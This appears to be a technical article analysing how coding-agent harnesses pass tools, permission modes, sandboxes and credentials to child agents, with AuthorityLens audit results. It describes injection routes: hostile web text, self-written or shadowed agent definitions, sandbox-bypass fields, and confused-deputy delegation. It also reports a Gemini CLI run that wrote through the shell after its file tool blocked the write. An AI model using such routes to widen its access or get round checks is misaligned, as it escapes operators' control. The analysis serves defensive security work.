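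Even a correctly spelled tool list can mislead. Anthropic's sample definition `no-writes` removes the Write and Edit tools but keeps Bash, which runs shell commands. Another sample, `safe-researcher`, has Read, Grep, Glob and Bash, and Anthropic says this child cannot edit or write files. But a child with a shell can do both if the permission rules let the command run, as in the previous section's example.

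### How Hermes took the choice of tools away from the model

Until the middle of 2026, Hermes let the model choose a child's toolsets, which are named groups of tools. An earlier edition of the official documentation, Nous Research's *子智能体委派* (the Chinese version of the page on delegation), is full of calls like this one:

```
delegate_task(tasks=[
  {"goal": "Research topic A", "toolsets": ["web"]},
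  {"goal": "Fix the build", "toolsets": ["terminal", "file"]}
])
```

That edition advised giving a child agent only `web` for research and only `file` for reviewing code without running it. No child agent could use certain tools, such as the one for sending messages on the user's behalf, even if the model requested them.

The October documentation states that `delegate_task` has no toolsets field for the model. Each child inherits its parent's toolsets, and Nous Research gives the reason: the model should not be able to grant a child capabilities that the parent lacks. A user whose delegated work needs more tools has to configure them for the parent before the conversation starts. The model now fills in the goal, the context, the role, an optional format for the answer, and a list of images. (The last of these is less innocent than it looks, since the harness opens whatever local file the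 model names and sends it to the child. Hermes applies the same restrictions there as to any other file the agent reads.)

The old field was probably less dangerous than that reason implies. According to comments in an unofficial copy of the tool's source file, *Delegate Tool*, stored in June 2026, a child received only the toolsets that the model requested and the parent also had. The comments also explain that comparing names alone would have wrongly denied `web` to a child whose parent had one large toolset that bundled everything. The code therefore worked out which smaller toolsets contained only tools the parent already had, and added those to the parent's list. If this worked as intended, the model could never use the field to widen a child's access beyond the parent's. Removing the field still protects users against mistakes in that comparison, which are easy to make.

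But the model can also no longer give a child fewer tools than the parent has. Suppose Ana's agent has a terminal and web access, and needs a summary of an unfamiliar web page that may contain hostile text. It could once have handed the page to a child that had only `web`. Now that child gets the terminal too. With this call, the only way to give the child fewer tools is to start with a parent that has fewer, and that parent may be unable to do the rest of the job.

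Removing the old field lost less than it might seem, because the field only partly restricted a child's tools. By default, the June code restored any toolsets that the parent had from MCP servers, even when the model had left them out of its request. If the parent was connected to a company database through MCP, a "web only" child would still have had access to it. Still, a safer version of the field could have let the model list toolsets to remove, along the lines of OpenClaw's `require`.

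### The command that launched an outside agent

The June copy of *Delegate Tool* also had two fields that gave the model much more direct power than `toolsets` did. `acp_command` named a program that Hermes would launch as the child, using ACP, and `acp_args` held its arguments. The model could set both for a whole call or for each task in a batch, and the schema accepted any text in them. The only restraint was an instruction in the description of `acp_command`, which told the model not to set it unless the user had explicitly said that a suitable program was installed. A model that is following instructions from a hostile web page may well ignore this one.

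The official project had these fields too. On 7 May 2026, teknium1 (2026) merged a correction to their descriptions, *fix(delegate): correct ACP docs*. The old descriptions suggested launching Claude Code this way, but Claude Code has no such option, so models were wasting calls on it. The new descriptions named GitHub's Copilot instead. The project labelled the change as low-priority documentation, and nobody in the discussion asked whether a model should be able to name the program to launch.

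An unofficial July copy of *Delegate Tool* has neither the command fields nor `toolsets` in its schema. The June copy already contains the wording that teknium1 merged, so if both copies are accurate, all three fields disappeared between 7 May and some time in July.

The July code also deletes `acp_command` and `acp_args` from every task in a batch before passing the batch on. The schema no longer offers these fields, but Hermes passes each task to the next function as a whole object. Without the deletion, an unlisted `acp_command`, like the made-up fields Ronacher saw, could still reach code that handles it. Top-level arguments don't need this step because the harness reads only specific fields by name.

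### Which model, and for how long

In Claude Code, the model can choose the child's language model by passing a short name such as `haiku` or `opus` with each call, but not a full model identifier. This choice overrides the definition file. An organisation can limit the choice to a list of permitted models, or remove it by setting the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBAGENT_MODEL_FORCE`. In OpenClaw and PraisonAI, the value in the call also overrides the operator's default. By contrast, in the standard Hermes setup the configuration file sets one model for all children, and if it sets none, they use the parent's.

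Systems differ in whether the model can limit how long an agent runs. In OpenClaw, the model can set `runTimeoutSeconds`, and the operator's value applies only if the model leaves it out. In Claude Code, the definition file sets the turn limit. Hermes used to let the model set the maximum number of turns, for instance 10 for a quick check of one file, but now takes it from the configuration file, where the default is 250.

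The table shows who chooses each setting, according to the documentation. "Model" means the model that makes the spawn call, "operator" includes a user who writes the configuration, and a dash means the answer is unclear from the documentation described here.

| Setting | Claude Code | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent | PraisonAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task text | Model | Model | Model | Model |
| Agent type | Model, from defined types | Model, from the operator's list | No types in the standard setup | Apparently model, from the operator's list if there is one |
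| Tools | Operator, otherwise inherited | Operator | Inherited, minus a fixed list | Apparently model |
| Permission mode | Operator, otherwise inherited | — | — | Apparently model |
| Sandbox | — | Inherited, but model can require one | Operator | — |
| Language model | Model, unless operator forces one | Model, otherwise operator or inherited | Operator, otherwise inherited | Apparently model, otherwise operator |
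| Credentials | — | Follow the agent type | Operator, otherwise inherited | — |
| Outside program as child | — | Model, if operator enables it | Model until mid-2026, now removed | — |
| Limit on time or turns | Operator | Model, otherwise operator | Operator | — |
| Right to create children | Operator | Operator | Model asks, within operator's limit | Operator sets the depth |

### Definition files that the model can write

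Several of the "operator" entries for Claude Code depend on who writes the definition files. Anthropic's introduction tells users to ask Claude to create them. Claude Code detects new or changed files in the definition folders within a few seconds and uses them for the next child without a restart. A model that can write to those folders can therefore define a child type with the tools it wants, then select that type in an ordinary call. Whether a person sees the change first depends on the permission rules for writing files.

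The model can also reuse the name of a built-in type. In Claude Code, the built-in type `Explore` can read files but has no editing tools. If a project contains its own definition called `Explore`, Claude Code uses that one instead, and a call that specifies `Explore` looks the same as before. Definitions that an organisation installs through its managed settings take priority over both project and personal ones, so administrators can use them to prevent chosen names from being redefined.

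A definition file can start processes as well as agents. It can contain hooks, which run commands, and the launch command for an MCP server, which Claude Code runs when the child agent starts. If the file is in a project folder, Claude Code runs neither the hooks nor the server until the user confirms that they trust the folder. Before version 2.1.238, it started these servers without checking for that confirmation. The confirmation covers the whole folder rather than each version of each file, so it gives little protection against a definition that the agent adds afterward. Files in the user's personal folder need no confirmation.

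Claude Code is stricter with agent definitions from plugins, which are packages of extensions that users install from others. It ignores the permission mode, hooks and MCP servers in these definitions, which Anthropic says is for security. A user who wants those settings has to copy the file into their own folder.

### Starting an ordinary process

An operator learns much less from a shell tool's list of fields. In early 2026, Claude Code's Bash tool took a command and an optional time limit, and the equivalent in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also had a field for the working directory. Neither had a field for environment variables, but the model could still set them, because a shell command can change folder, set variables and start any program with any arguments. For the same reason, removing a `working_directory` field only makes it less convenient for the model to choose the folder.

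Operators therefore have to control the conditions a command runs under or try to judge the command by its text. Controlling the conditions works better where it is possible. Codex has a setting for which environment variables a command receives, and Nous Research's *Security* lists a similar filter in Hermes for the processes that run MCP servers. If the harness withholds a key from the environment, the command cannot read it there, however the model words the command.

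Judging a command's text is harder, but Claude Code does some of this when a child agent works in its own copy of a repository. Any command fails if its working directory is the main copy. Claude Code also refuses a Bash command if it cannot determine from the text that any use of Git will stay inside the child's copy, for example because the program's name is computed only when the command runs. For PowerShell, the Windows shell, it checks only the working directory.

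Operators can add their own checks with a hook. Anthropic's example is a child that should only read from a database. Before each Bash command runs, a script searches its text for words such as `INSERT`, `DELETE` and `DROP`, and blocks the command if it finds one. This would stop an accidental write, but not a command that ran a file containing the same words, because the script checks only the command's text. Anthropic also warns that on macOS and Linux the script must be marked as executable, or the hook "fails instead of blocking anything". An operator who forgot this step would leave the child with an unrestricted shell while believing the check was working.

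In Hermes, some commands need a person's approval, but a child working in the background may have nobody to ask. According to comments in both copies of the source, a prompt from a child in the command-line version would freeze the program, because the parent is already using the keyboard. By default, Hermes therefore denies any command from a child that it classifies as dangerous. If the operator turns on `subagent_auto_approve`, Hermes approves all such commands and records a warning. Either way, whoever wrote the configuration decided in advance how to handle the child's command.

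### Asking to run outside the sandbox

Commands sometimes fail because the sandbox blocks something they need, such as a download. Claude Code and Codex have both given the model a field for requesting to run a command outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, as of early 2026, this was the Bash tool's optional `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` field. A call that set it still had to pass the ordinary permission check, which normally asked the user for approval, but not if the user had switched to the mode that skips permission prompts. If an operator set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`, Claude Code ignored the field, but any commands the operator had listed as exceptions still ran outside the sandbox.

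In Codex at that time, the model asked to run a command outside the sandbox by setting `sandbox_permissions` to `require_escalated` and writing a short explanation in the `justification` field. Under the `on-request` approval policy, the user decided, while under `never`, Codex refused the request without asking anyone. The `never` policy stops Codex from asking for approval but does not create a sandbox, so an operator who wants commands confined must also choose a sandbox mode that confines them. With `never` and full access, commands already run outside a sandbox, so the model has no need to ask.

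These fields are clearly authority-bearing, but they can be useful. Without such a field, a user whose build keeps failing may turn the sandbox off for the whole session, whereas a request made through the field covers only one command. This benefit depends on somebody actually judging the request. The accompanying explanation doesn't protect against an attacker, because the model writes both the request and the explanation.

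### What the documentation leaves open

A list of fields shows what a vendor intends the model to control, but not whether the harness enforces the rest. PraisonAI's documentation, for example, shows how a developer can supply a function that builds the child agents. The sample function accepts a name, a list of tools and a language model, but no permission mode, yet the result of a call still reports a mode such as `plan`. The example doesn't show whether anything stops a child in `plan` mode from writing files. If nothing does, `plan` offers no protection and `bypass_permissions` adds no danger.

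A schema can list settings that have no effect and omit settings that the code still reads. In the July copy of Hermes, the schema still lists `background`, with a note that it has no effect. The schema omits `max_iterations`, the number of turns, but the code that receives the call still reads it and passes it on. Whether the value then changes anything depends on a later function.

The two editions of the Hermes material also differed on what happened when the model left `toolsets` empty. The documentation listed terminal, file and web as the default, while the schema given to the model described the child as inheriting the parent's toolsets. Under the documented default, the child of a parent with only web access would also have received terminal and file access, unless the intersection with the parent's toolsets removed them.

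Source code answers more of these questions, but only for the path a call takes. According to a comment in the July copy, calls normally reach `delegate_task` through a different file, and the code beside the schema handles the rare exceptions. A developer who removed a dangerous field from one path could easily overlook the other. Confirming that a field has no effect requires sending a call that contains it and checking the settings the child actually runs with.

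## What a child agent receives from its parent

The harness, rather than the spawn call, supplies most of the settings a child agent runs with. In Claude Code, the model may write only a task and an agent type, yet the child also starts with a permission mode, a working folder, a language model, a set of tools and usually the project's instruction files. The harness often uses a different rule to set each one.

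### Four rules for filling in a setting

A harness can determine a child agent's setting by copying the parent's value, intersecting that value with the request, recomputing the setting from the child's profile, or resetting it to a safe default. Suppose Ana's agent has the read, edit and shell tools and asks for a child with read, edit and web. The child's profile lists read and web, and the harness's safe default is read alone.

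| Rule | Child's tools | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the parent's value | read, edit, shell | The child gets more than its job needs |
| Intersect with the request | read, edit | The child is only as restricted as the request |
| Recompute from the child's profile | read, web | The child escapes a limit on its parent, here the lack of web |
| Reset to a safe default | read | The child cannot do its job |

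Hermes Agent copies a parent's toolsets to its child, so a child that only has to read an unfamiliar web page also gets the terminal. Plugins, which are extensions written in ordinary code, can narrow a child's access. According to Nous Research's *Public Subagent Lifecycle API*, a plugin can pass a list of allowed toolsets, and Hermes rejects the request if the list includes any that the parent lacks. Hermes also returns an error if a plugin asks to block a single tool or change the working folder, because it cannot yet support these safely. This is better than running the child without the restriction.

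Hermes can also recompute a child's settings, because an operator can let children run as other Hermes profiles, each with its own model, credentials and skills. Nous Research warns that listing a profile for this purpose lets the parent's children use that profile's credentials and terminal policy. If Ana's everyday profile has strict terminal rules and her `coder` profile has loose ones, a misled parent can avoid the strict rules by running a child as `coder`.

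The reset rule applies to commands that Hermes classifies as dangerous. In the command-line version, a child cannot run them by default, even if its parent can. If the child's job needs such a command, the job fails even when Ana is at the keyboard and would have approved the command.

### Permission modes in Claude Code

Claude Code copies the permission mode in some cases and takes it from the child's definition file in others. In `default` mode, it asks the user about calls that need permission. `acceptEdits` approves file edits and common file commands in the working folder, `auto` leaves decisions to a classifier model, and `bypassPermissions` skips nearly all prompts. `plan` permits only read-only exploration, and `dontAsk` refuses any call that would otherwise need a prompt. According to Anthropic, the main conversation's mode determines whether the `permissionMode` line in the file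 counts:

| Main conversation's mode | Child's mode |
|---|---|
| `bypassPermissions`, `acceptEdits` or `auto` | The same mode, regardless of the file |
| `plan` | `plan`, regardless of the file |
| `default` or `dontAsk` | The mode in the file, with two exceptions, or the main conversation's if the file has none |

The `date-investigator` file in the previous section sets the permission mode to `plan`. If Ana switches her main conversation to `acceptEdits` to avoid approving every change, the investigator runs in `acceptEdits` too. It still has no editing tools, because its `tools` line lists only Read, Grep and Glob. But if a definition included editing tools and relied on `plan` to block them, the switch would remove that protection.

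Under the last row of the table, a child can also have more freedom than its parent. For example, a definition file can set `acceptEdits` for the child while the main conversation is in `default`, which violates attenuation for this setting. The extra authority comes from whoever wrote the file, which matters because the model can often write these files too. There are two exceptions. A child can have `bypassPermissions` only if the main conversation has it, and `auto` has no effect where that mode is unavailable. Claude Code added the first exception in version 2.1.267, so in earlier versions a definition file could apparently turn off the prompts for a child alone.

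Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a May 2026 guide to its toolkit for building agents, warns developers about child agents copying the parent's permission mode. A child may have different standing instructions from the main agent and behave less cautiously, yet in bypass mode it gets "full, autonomous system access without any approval prompts". The guide recommends deny rules for blocking particular tools, because the harness checks these before the mode. A list of allowed tools only approves those tools in advance, so an agent with only Read on the list can still use Bash in bypass mode.

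In Claude Code, a deny rule such as `Bash(git push *)` in the settings file applies to the main conversation and its children. The same text in the `disallowedTools` line of a child's definition removes Bash from that child entirely. This may break the child's task, but it does not give the child more access than the operator intended.

Claude Code ignores `permissionMode` in agent definitions that come from plugins, so those children presumably run in the main conversation's mode. This stops a plugin author from loosening the mode, but also from setting it to `plan` as a precaution. A plugin author who wants a read-only child therefore has to restrict its tools.

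### Tools that a child gains or loses

If a Claude Code agent definition has no `tools` line, the child inherits the main conversation's tools, including those from MCP servers, with some exceptions such as the tool for asking the user questions. A child that runs in the background, as most do by default, keeps only about twenty built-in tools. These still include the shell, file editing and web access, and the child keeps every MCP tool, so the removals do little to contain a child misled by hostile text.

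A definition can also give a child tools that the main conversation lacks, by naming additional MCP servers. The `memory` line adds tools less obviously. It gives the child a folder of notes that lasts between conversations, and automatically enables Read, Write and Edit so that the child can manage the notes. Anthropic does not say whether these tools work only in that folder, so anyone who adds memory to a read-only reviewer should test whether the reviewer can now change the code.

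A fork is a child that starts with the parent's whole conversation. In Claude Code, it also gets exactly the parent's tools, including those usually removed from child agents. Claude can start forks on its own by default, so a narrow definition for one type of child does not stop the model from choosing a fork instead. An operator can prevent this by denying `Agent(fork)`.

Hermes removes several tools from every child even if the parent has them, including those for sending messages, scheduling jobs and writing to shared memory. In the unofficial July copy of *Delegate Tool*, children also lost `execute_code`, which runs scripts, but by October the documentation listed it among the tools they keep.

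OpenClaw starts with the tool policy of the parent or of the agent named in the call, then removes more tools from the child. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy*, the removed tools include those for scheduling jobs and sending messages to other sessions, and an ordinary allow rule cannot restore them. An operator can add a final allowlist for children, but it can only narrow the remaining set.

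The model can avoid some of these removals by setting the field `visible` to true, which creates a lasting session that the user can open and type into. In October, the documentation applied the removals to visible sessions too, but in November, OpenClaw described these sessions as exempt and able to use message and session tools. A field that looks like a display option therefore affects which tools the session can use. Visible sessions still inherit sandbox, sender and channel restrictions, and OpenClaw refuses to create a visible session if a tool policy restricts the person who made the request.

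Operators sometimes want a child to have more tools than its parent. OpenClaw's documentation describes an `intake` agent that handles incoming requests but cannot run commands or edit files. With the setting `delegateToolsTo`, an operator can let it hand work to a `coder` agent that can do both. The setting lifts only the intake agent's own list of denied tools, and the coder cannot pass the exception on to a third agent. The model cannot set `delegateToolsTo` in a spawn call. But the intake agent still writes the coder's task, so hostile text that misleads the intake agent may turn the coder into a confused deputy that runs a harmful command.

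### Credentials, identity and model

Hermes children inherit their parent's API key (the secret that identifies a customer to an online service), provider settings and credential pool. The pool is a group of keys that Hermes can rotate when one reaches its usage limit. If the operator configures a separate provider for children, they use that provider's credentials instead. In Claude Code, a child whose definition refers to an existing MCP server shares the parent's connection to it, so the server cannot use the connection to tell the child from the parent.

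OpenClaw recomputes login details from the child's agent name, but it also adds a shared set as a fallback. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* says that the shared details are always available and that full isolation "is not supported yet". A separate agent created for untrusted work can therefore still use a key that the operator left out of its profile if the shared set contains that key.

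OpenClaw can also serve several people at once. A child normally keeps the authority of the person whose request started the work, but the model can select another admitted participant's authority through the spawn call's optional `user` field. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference* notes that selecting a person does not show that they requested or approved the work. If Ana and an administrator share a conversation, instructions in a hostile document could lead the model to start a child under the administrator's name. OpenClaw checks what the selected person may currently do, but that check does not help if the person has broad access.

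The choice of model affects security even when permissions stay the same. In all three products, a child normally uses its parent's model. In OpenClaw, if the call names a different agent, the child uses that agent's configured model instead. Nous Research suggests an expensive model for planning and cheaper ones for the children, which saves money because the children do most of the work. But in Mellafe Zuvic's tests, the cheaper models attempted the attacker's action far more often than the flagship models. A child that runs on a cheaper model with permissions copied from its parent may therefore be the easiest agent in the system to mislead, and it can do nearly as much damage as the parent.

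### Sandbox and working folder

OpenClaw does not let a sandboxed agent start an unsandboxed child. This is harder to guarantee when the child is an outside program that runs through ACP, because OpenClaw's tool lists do not control that program's own tools. OpenClaw refuses to start such a program at a restricted person's request if it cannot enforce the inherited limits on tools and files.

In Claude Code and Hermes, children normally work in the same folder as their parent. Both products can instead give a child a Git worktree, a separate working copy of the repository with its own branch. Claude Code by default starts this copy from the repository's default branch, while Hermes starts it from the parent's current commit. If Ana has committed half a fix on her own branch, a Claude Code child whose worktree starts from the default branch does not see it and may report the bug she is already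 fixing.

A child can also lose its isolation. Hermes creates worktrees only for Git repositories on the local machine. Otherwise, or if creating the worktree fails, it "degrades silently" to the shared folder, and an operator who turned the setting on to protect the parent's files gets no error. According to an earlier edition of Anthropic's documentation, a command from an isolated child in Claude Code could run in the main copy if the worktree had disappeared, until version 2.1.203 made such commands fail.

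In Claude Code, naming a child agent can also remove its worktree isolation. If the user has enabled agent teams, a feature for coordinated groups of agents, and the model gives a new child a `name`, the child usually becomes a "teammate". A teammate ignores the worktree setting in its definition file and works in the main session's folder unless the model also requests isolation in the call.

OpenClaw lets the model set a child's working folder with the `cwd` field. A sandboxed child must stay in its own workspace, and a child working for a restricted person cannot choose another folder at all. The field changes where the tools work, but not where OpenClaw looks for the agent's standing instructions, so a child can work on one project under instructions written for another.

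### The conversation and the project's instructions

Children in all three products usually start with a fresh conversation and a task that the parent writes. Hostile text that the parent has read therefore does not automatically reach the child, though the parent can still pass it on by repeating it in the task. A forked child lacks this protection because it receives everything the parent has read.

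OpenClaw gives a child a copy of its parent's conversation (a fork) by default if the child is tied to a particular chat thread. For other children, the model has to request a fork. A forked child must use the same agent as its parent. If the parent's conversation is too long, OpenClaw starts the child with a clean one and tells the parent. For children that run on Codex, the copy can include earlier tool output with secrets unmasked, so a password the parent once printed may reach a child that doesn't need it.

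Most children also receive the project's instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which contain conventions for agents working on the code. Hermes includes them in every child's standing instructions when the parent has a workspace. Claude Code loads them for most children, but not for its built-in Explore and Plan types. These files let a child follow local rules without having to rediscover them, but anyone who can change one can also give instructions to almost every new child.

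If Ana's `CLAUDE.md` tells agents to ignore the `vendor` folder, an Explore child won't receive that rule, because it starts without the file. Anthropic advises users to repeat such a rule in the request when the child needs it. A deny rule in the settings is safer for a folder that agents must never touch, because it applies even if the child has read no instructions.

### How many generations may follow

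The right to create further children varies more between products than any other inherited setting. By default, Hermes allows one generation below the main agent, Claude Code allows three, and OpenClaw allows five. OpenClaw's default was one in May 2026, when children had no tools for managing sessions. By September, a child that had not reached the depth limit received tools for creating children and reading their histories. Operators who upgraded without setting a limit therefore gave their existing agents more power to delegate.

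The products also limit how many children run at once. In Claude Code, the model cannot start a new child while 20 are running, but it can resume finished ones without a check, so more than 20 can run. Such limits work only if every kind of child inherits them. OSV's *CVE-2026-44997* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how a restricted OpenClaw child could start ACP children that did not inherit limits on depth, number or permitted agents. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.4.22.

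### Where a child's approval requests go

When a Claude Code child needs permission, the prompt appears in the main session, and for a background child it names the agent. The user can refuse that one call and let the child continue. If the user instead grants permission for the rest of the session, it applies to the whole session, including the main conversation. Ana may therefore think she has trusted only one investigator with a command when she has also trusted its parent.

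A message from another agent cannot answer a permission prompt or change a child's permission settings. Claude Code also labels a child's report as the child's own words, so that a sentence such as "the user has approved this" does not count as the user's approval. The label is only text, and the parent's model could still act on the claim. The protection comes from the permission check on the parent's next call.

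In the command-line version of Hermes, a child cannot ask the user for approval. The comments in *Delegate Tool* explain that each child runs in a worker thread, while the function that asks the user belongs to the parent's thread. Hermes gives each worker thread a replacement function that refuses dangerous commands unless `subagent_auto_approve` is on. Each session that runs through a chat service has its own approval queue and does not need the replacement.

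When a sandboxed OpenClaw agent tries to run a command on a real machine, OpenClaw applies the stricter of the central configuration and the approval settings stored on that machine, according to its *Exec approvals*. A machine set to ask every time therefore still prompts for approval, even if the session's settings are looser. This is another use of intersection, here between two trusted values. OpenClaw skips these approvals if the operator has given the agent full elevated access.

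### When the user tightens a setting while a child is running

A harness can record a child's settings when it creates the child or look them up before each action. OpenClaw does both. Suppose Ana runs an OpenClaw agent in a group chat, and `toolsBySender` gives her colleague Ben access to the shell. Ben asks for some work, and the agent starts a child. If Ana then removes Ben's access in `toolsBySender`, the running child keeps its shell access, because OpenClaw recorded Ben's policy when it created the child. If she denies the shell to everyone, the child loses access, because OpenClaw uses the current general rules. OpenClaw also looks up Ben's current policy if he sends the child a new message from the chat.

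In May, OpenClaw recorded each child's role when the child started, partly so that a restored session could not regain the power to create children. By September, OpenClaw also applied the current depth limit to existing sessions. Lowering the limit therefore restricts children that are already running, but raising it gives them new tools.

A live link is safer when the user tightens a setting, while a snapshot is safer when the user loosens one. A harness can combine them by allowing an action only if both the recorded and the current policy allow it:

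```
allowed now  =  allowed at creation  ∩  allowed by current policy
```

OpenClaw's `delegateToolsTo` comes close to this. Existing children do not gain tools when an operator adds the permission. If the operator removes it, OpenClaw rejects later actions that depend on it but cannot undo effects that have already begun.

Other settings take effect only for new children. When a Hermes user changes the children's model in the desktop application, running children keep the old one. Claude Code applies edits to a definition file the next time it creates a child of that type, and a finished child that the model resumes keeps the tool set from its first run. In Anthropic's toolkit, a new permission mode applies at once to all later tool requests, but the guide does not say whether that includes requests from children already running. A user who tightens a setting because something looks wrong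 should also stop the running children. In Hermes and OpenClaw, the `/stop` command stops a session's children and their descendants.

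## Audits of the access child agents really have

A list of settings does not show everything a child agent can do, because one permission can make up for the lack of another. In a 2026 audit, one research team counted what agents in three coding products could achieve and who else had to take part. In another audit that year, a second team assumed that an attacker already controlled one agent and studied what reached the agents around it.

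### Counting outcomes instead of settings

AuthorityLens, a method for measuring authority that appeared in September 2026, covers the coding agents Codex (OpenAI), Gemini CLI (Google) and OpenCode. Its researchers listed 599 outcomes, such as reading a project's secret keys, deleting a folder, changing a password or deploying an application. Each entry specifies only the result, so an agent may delete the folder with a file tool or a shell command, as long as the folder disappears and unrelated files survive.

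The researchers then used source code and controlled experiments to work out which outcomes were possible in 13 configurations and which participants each outcome needed. A participant is a person or an AI model that must act or make a new decision. A sandbox does not count because it is ordinary software. Someone who gave permission in advance does not count either.

The method has three measures. System Authority is the share of the 599 outcomes that a configuration makes possible, including those that require approval. Authority Separation is the average size of the smallest group of participants that can achieve each possible outcome. Principal Authority is a single participant's average score over all 599 outcomes. The score for each outcome depends on the smallest group that can achieve it, includes the participant, and has no unnecessary members. The participant scores 1 if it can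 act alone, 1/2 if it needs one other, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if there is no such group.

In Codex's Ask mode, commands run in a sandbox and the user approves any access beyond it. The main agent can achieve 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, and the remaining two are impossible:

```
System Authority             (318 + 279) / 599             = 0.997
Authority Separation         (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597     = 1.47
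Principal Authority, agent   (318 × 1 + 279 × 1/2) / 599   = 0.764
Principal Authority, user    (279 × 1/2) / 599             = 0.233
```

In Full Access mode, which has neither the sandbox nor the approvals, the agent can achieve all 599 outcomes alone and scores 1.000. Switching to this mode makes only two more outcomes possible, but it also lets the agent achieve 279 others without involving the user.

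### Children that match their parent

A Codex child keeps its parent's approval policy, reviewer, working folder and permission profile, so it also scores 0.764 in Ask mode and 1.000 in Full Access. The researchers call it authority replication when a new agent gets authority that an existing agent also keeps in full. If Ana's agent starts ten children in Ask mode, eleven agents can each achieve 318 outcomes alone. The extra agents add no checks, because each outcome still needs as many participants as before. But an attacker now has eleven agents to try to mislead and needs to succeed with only one.

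| Product and mode | Main agent's score | Children's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Codex, Full Access | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 0.896 | 0.896 for every type, including Explore |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 0.527 | Generalist 0.527, Investigator 0.115, CLI Help 0 |

OpenCode's Explore child is meant for searching code and may not use the editing tool. It still has a shell, through which it can achieve all 537 outcomes that the main agent can, so denying it the editing tool does not change its score.

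Some of OpenCode's tool permissions grow when an agent delegates. The main agent needs the user's approval to open a project's `.env` file, which often holds secret keys, with the file-reading tool, but an Explore child does not. In Plan mode, the main agent cannot change ordinary project files with the editing tool, but it can start a Build child that can, although OpenCode's description of the workflow does not list Build as an option in that mode. Both cases break attenuation for the tool concerned. Neither affects the overall scores, because the main agent could already get the same results through its shell.

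Gemini CLI's Investigator has much less authority than its parent, the main agent. It can read and search but has no shell, and it can achieve 69 outcomes, all without the user, which gives it a score of 0.115. The main agent scores 0.527 in Default mode, where it can achieve 79 outcomes alone and 473 with the user. The Generalist child receives nearly all of the main agent's tools, including the shell, and matches its authority. An operator who wants a child with little authority should therefore first check whether it has a shell.

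The scores for Codex children are based on source code showing that they keep their parent's permissions, and on the assumption that agents with the same permissions have the same opportunities. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide a check from live runs of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They ran each product five times in each of three permission modes, using fresh containers, and inspected the containers afterwards instead of relying on the agents' reports. In all 45 runs, a child wrote outside the project folder if and only if its parent could.

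This extends the finding to Claude Code, though only for one kind of access. A child with a narrow definition file, such as Ana's `date-investigator`, should still be unable to write anywhere, because it has neither a shell nor an editing tool. Five runs are also too few to rule out exceptions. The team calculated that five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%.

### Requiring a second participant

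Authority separation prevents one participant from acting alone by requiring another. Gemini CLI does this with Model Review, an optional feature in which a second model judges actions before they run. In Yolo mode, where the user approves almost nothing, the main agent can achieve 545 outcomes alone. With Model Review on, it can achieve alone only the 11 that finish before the review. The main agent's score falls from 0.916 to 0.468, and the reviewer scores 0.450. The number of possible outcomes stays at 552 because the reviewer can approve any of them.

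Once a child agent is running, it can usually act without any decision from its parent, so creating a child does not by itself make the parent a second participant in the child's actions. For example, a coordinating agent that hands out work to five children checks none of their actions unless the harness requires its agreement before they act.

Authority Separation also counts careful and careless reviewers equally. The researchers supplied the approvals themselves, so their figures identify where a reviewer could stop an action but don't measure whether one would. The reviewer also may not be fully independent of the agent. Li and colleagues point out that the reviewing models in Claude Code and Codex read text that the agent controls, but the researchers did not try to mislead a reviewer this way.

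### Checking a request and limiting what it can reach

A harness can check the text of a command, or it can put a boundary around a resource, as a sandbox does. AuthorityLens found that the command checks in Codex and OpenCode miss some requests that have the same effect as those they are meant to stop. The researchers reported this privately to both projects in September.

They examined what this meant for eight outcomes that involve deleting files, five inside the project folder and three outside it:

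| | Codex, Ask mode | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| What the check does with a plain request | Sends all eight deletions to the user | Sends the three outside deletions to the user |
| Inside the project, if the check misses the request | Agent can delete alone | Agent can already delete alone |
| Outside the project, if the check misses the request | Agent still needs the user | Agent can delete alone |

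Codex's sandbox still protected the files outside the project because it blocks a deletion when the program requests it from the operating system, however the agent words the command. A check on the command itself has to recognise every way of writing the same deletion. OpenCode had no sandbox around the shell, so nothing else protected the files once the check failed. Codex's sandbox did not protect files inside the project, because it is designed to let the agent change them.

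An agent may get around a check without any attacker. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, but its shell could still write there in bypass mode. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, four times after the file tool had blocked the write.

OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the editing tool but keeps the shell, and it allows the same 537 outcomes as Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, which reduces the possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

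A "read-only" profile can restrict a child agent's access to files without stopping it from changing other resources. In Codex's Auto mode, a model called the Guardian runs with such a profile and reviews requests in place of the user. The researchers found 134 outcomes that the Guardian could achieve alone. Most were reads, but it could also change the state of a shell or terminal and, in one case, undo pending changes in a database through a connection that was already open. An operator who gives a child a read-only profile should therefore check what else the child can change.

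### What it means that an outcome is reachable

For each of the 318 outcomes that a Codex agent can achieve alone in Ask mode, the researchers found a method that worked in the version they examined in August 2026. They did not measure how often a model would attempt these methods, or how often hostile text could cause it to. A later version may block these methods or allow new ones.

One working example is enough to show that an outcome is possible, but showing that it is impossible requires ruling out every method, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some. A missed method could make more outcomes possible or reduce the number of participants an outcome needs. System Authority is therefore a minimum, and the number of participants given for each outcome is a maximum. A single agent's score could be too high or too low.

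All outcomes also have equal weight, so reading the first two lines of a file counts as much as deploying an application. A child that could read only Ana's secret keys would score close to zero but could still do serious harm. Each outcome has its own starting conditions, which may include working credentials or administrator rights, and an agent could do less on a machine without them. The scores are most useful for comparing a parent with its children, or one mode with another, under the same conditions.

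### What a compromised parent passes on

AuthorityLens measures what a child could do. Cai and colleagues studied how a child might come to misuse that authority. They looked at OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and Agent Zero, another open-source agent framework, and tested three invariants, or rules that a system must always satisfy:

- A child may have only the memory that its memory mode allows: all of the parent's, a selected part, or none.
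- A child may use only the resources assigned to its role.
- An agent may stop another only if it has the right to stop agents and is either the other's parent or the main agent.

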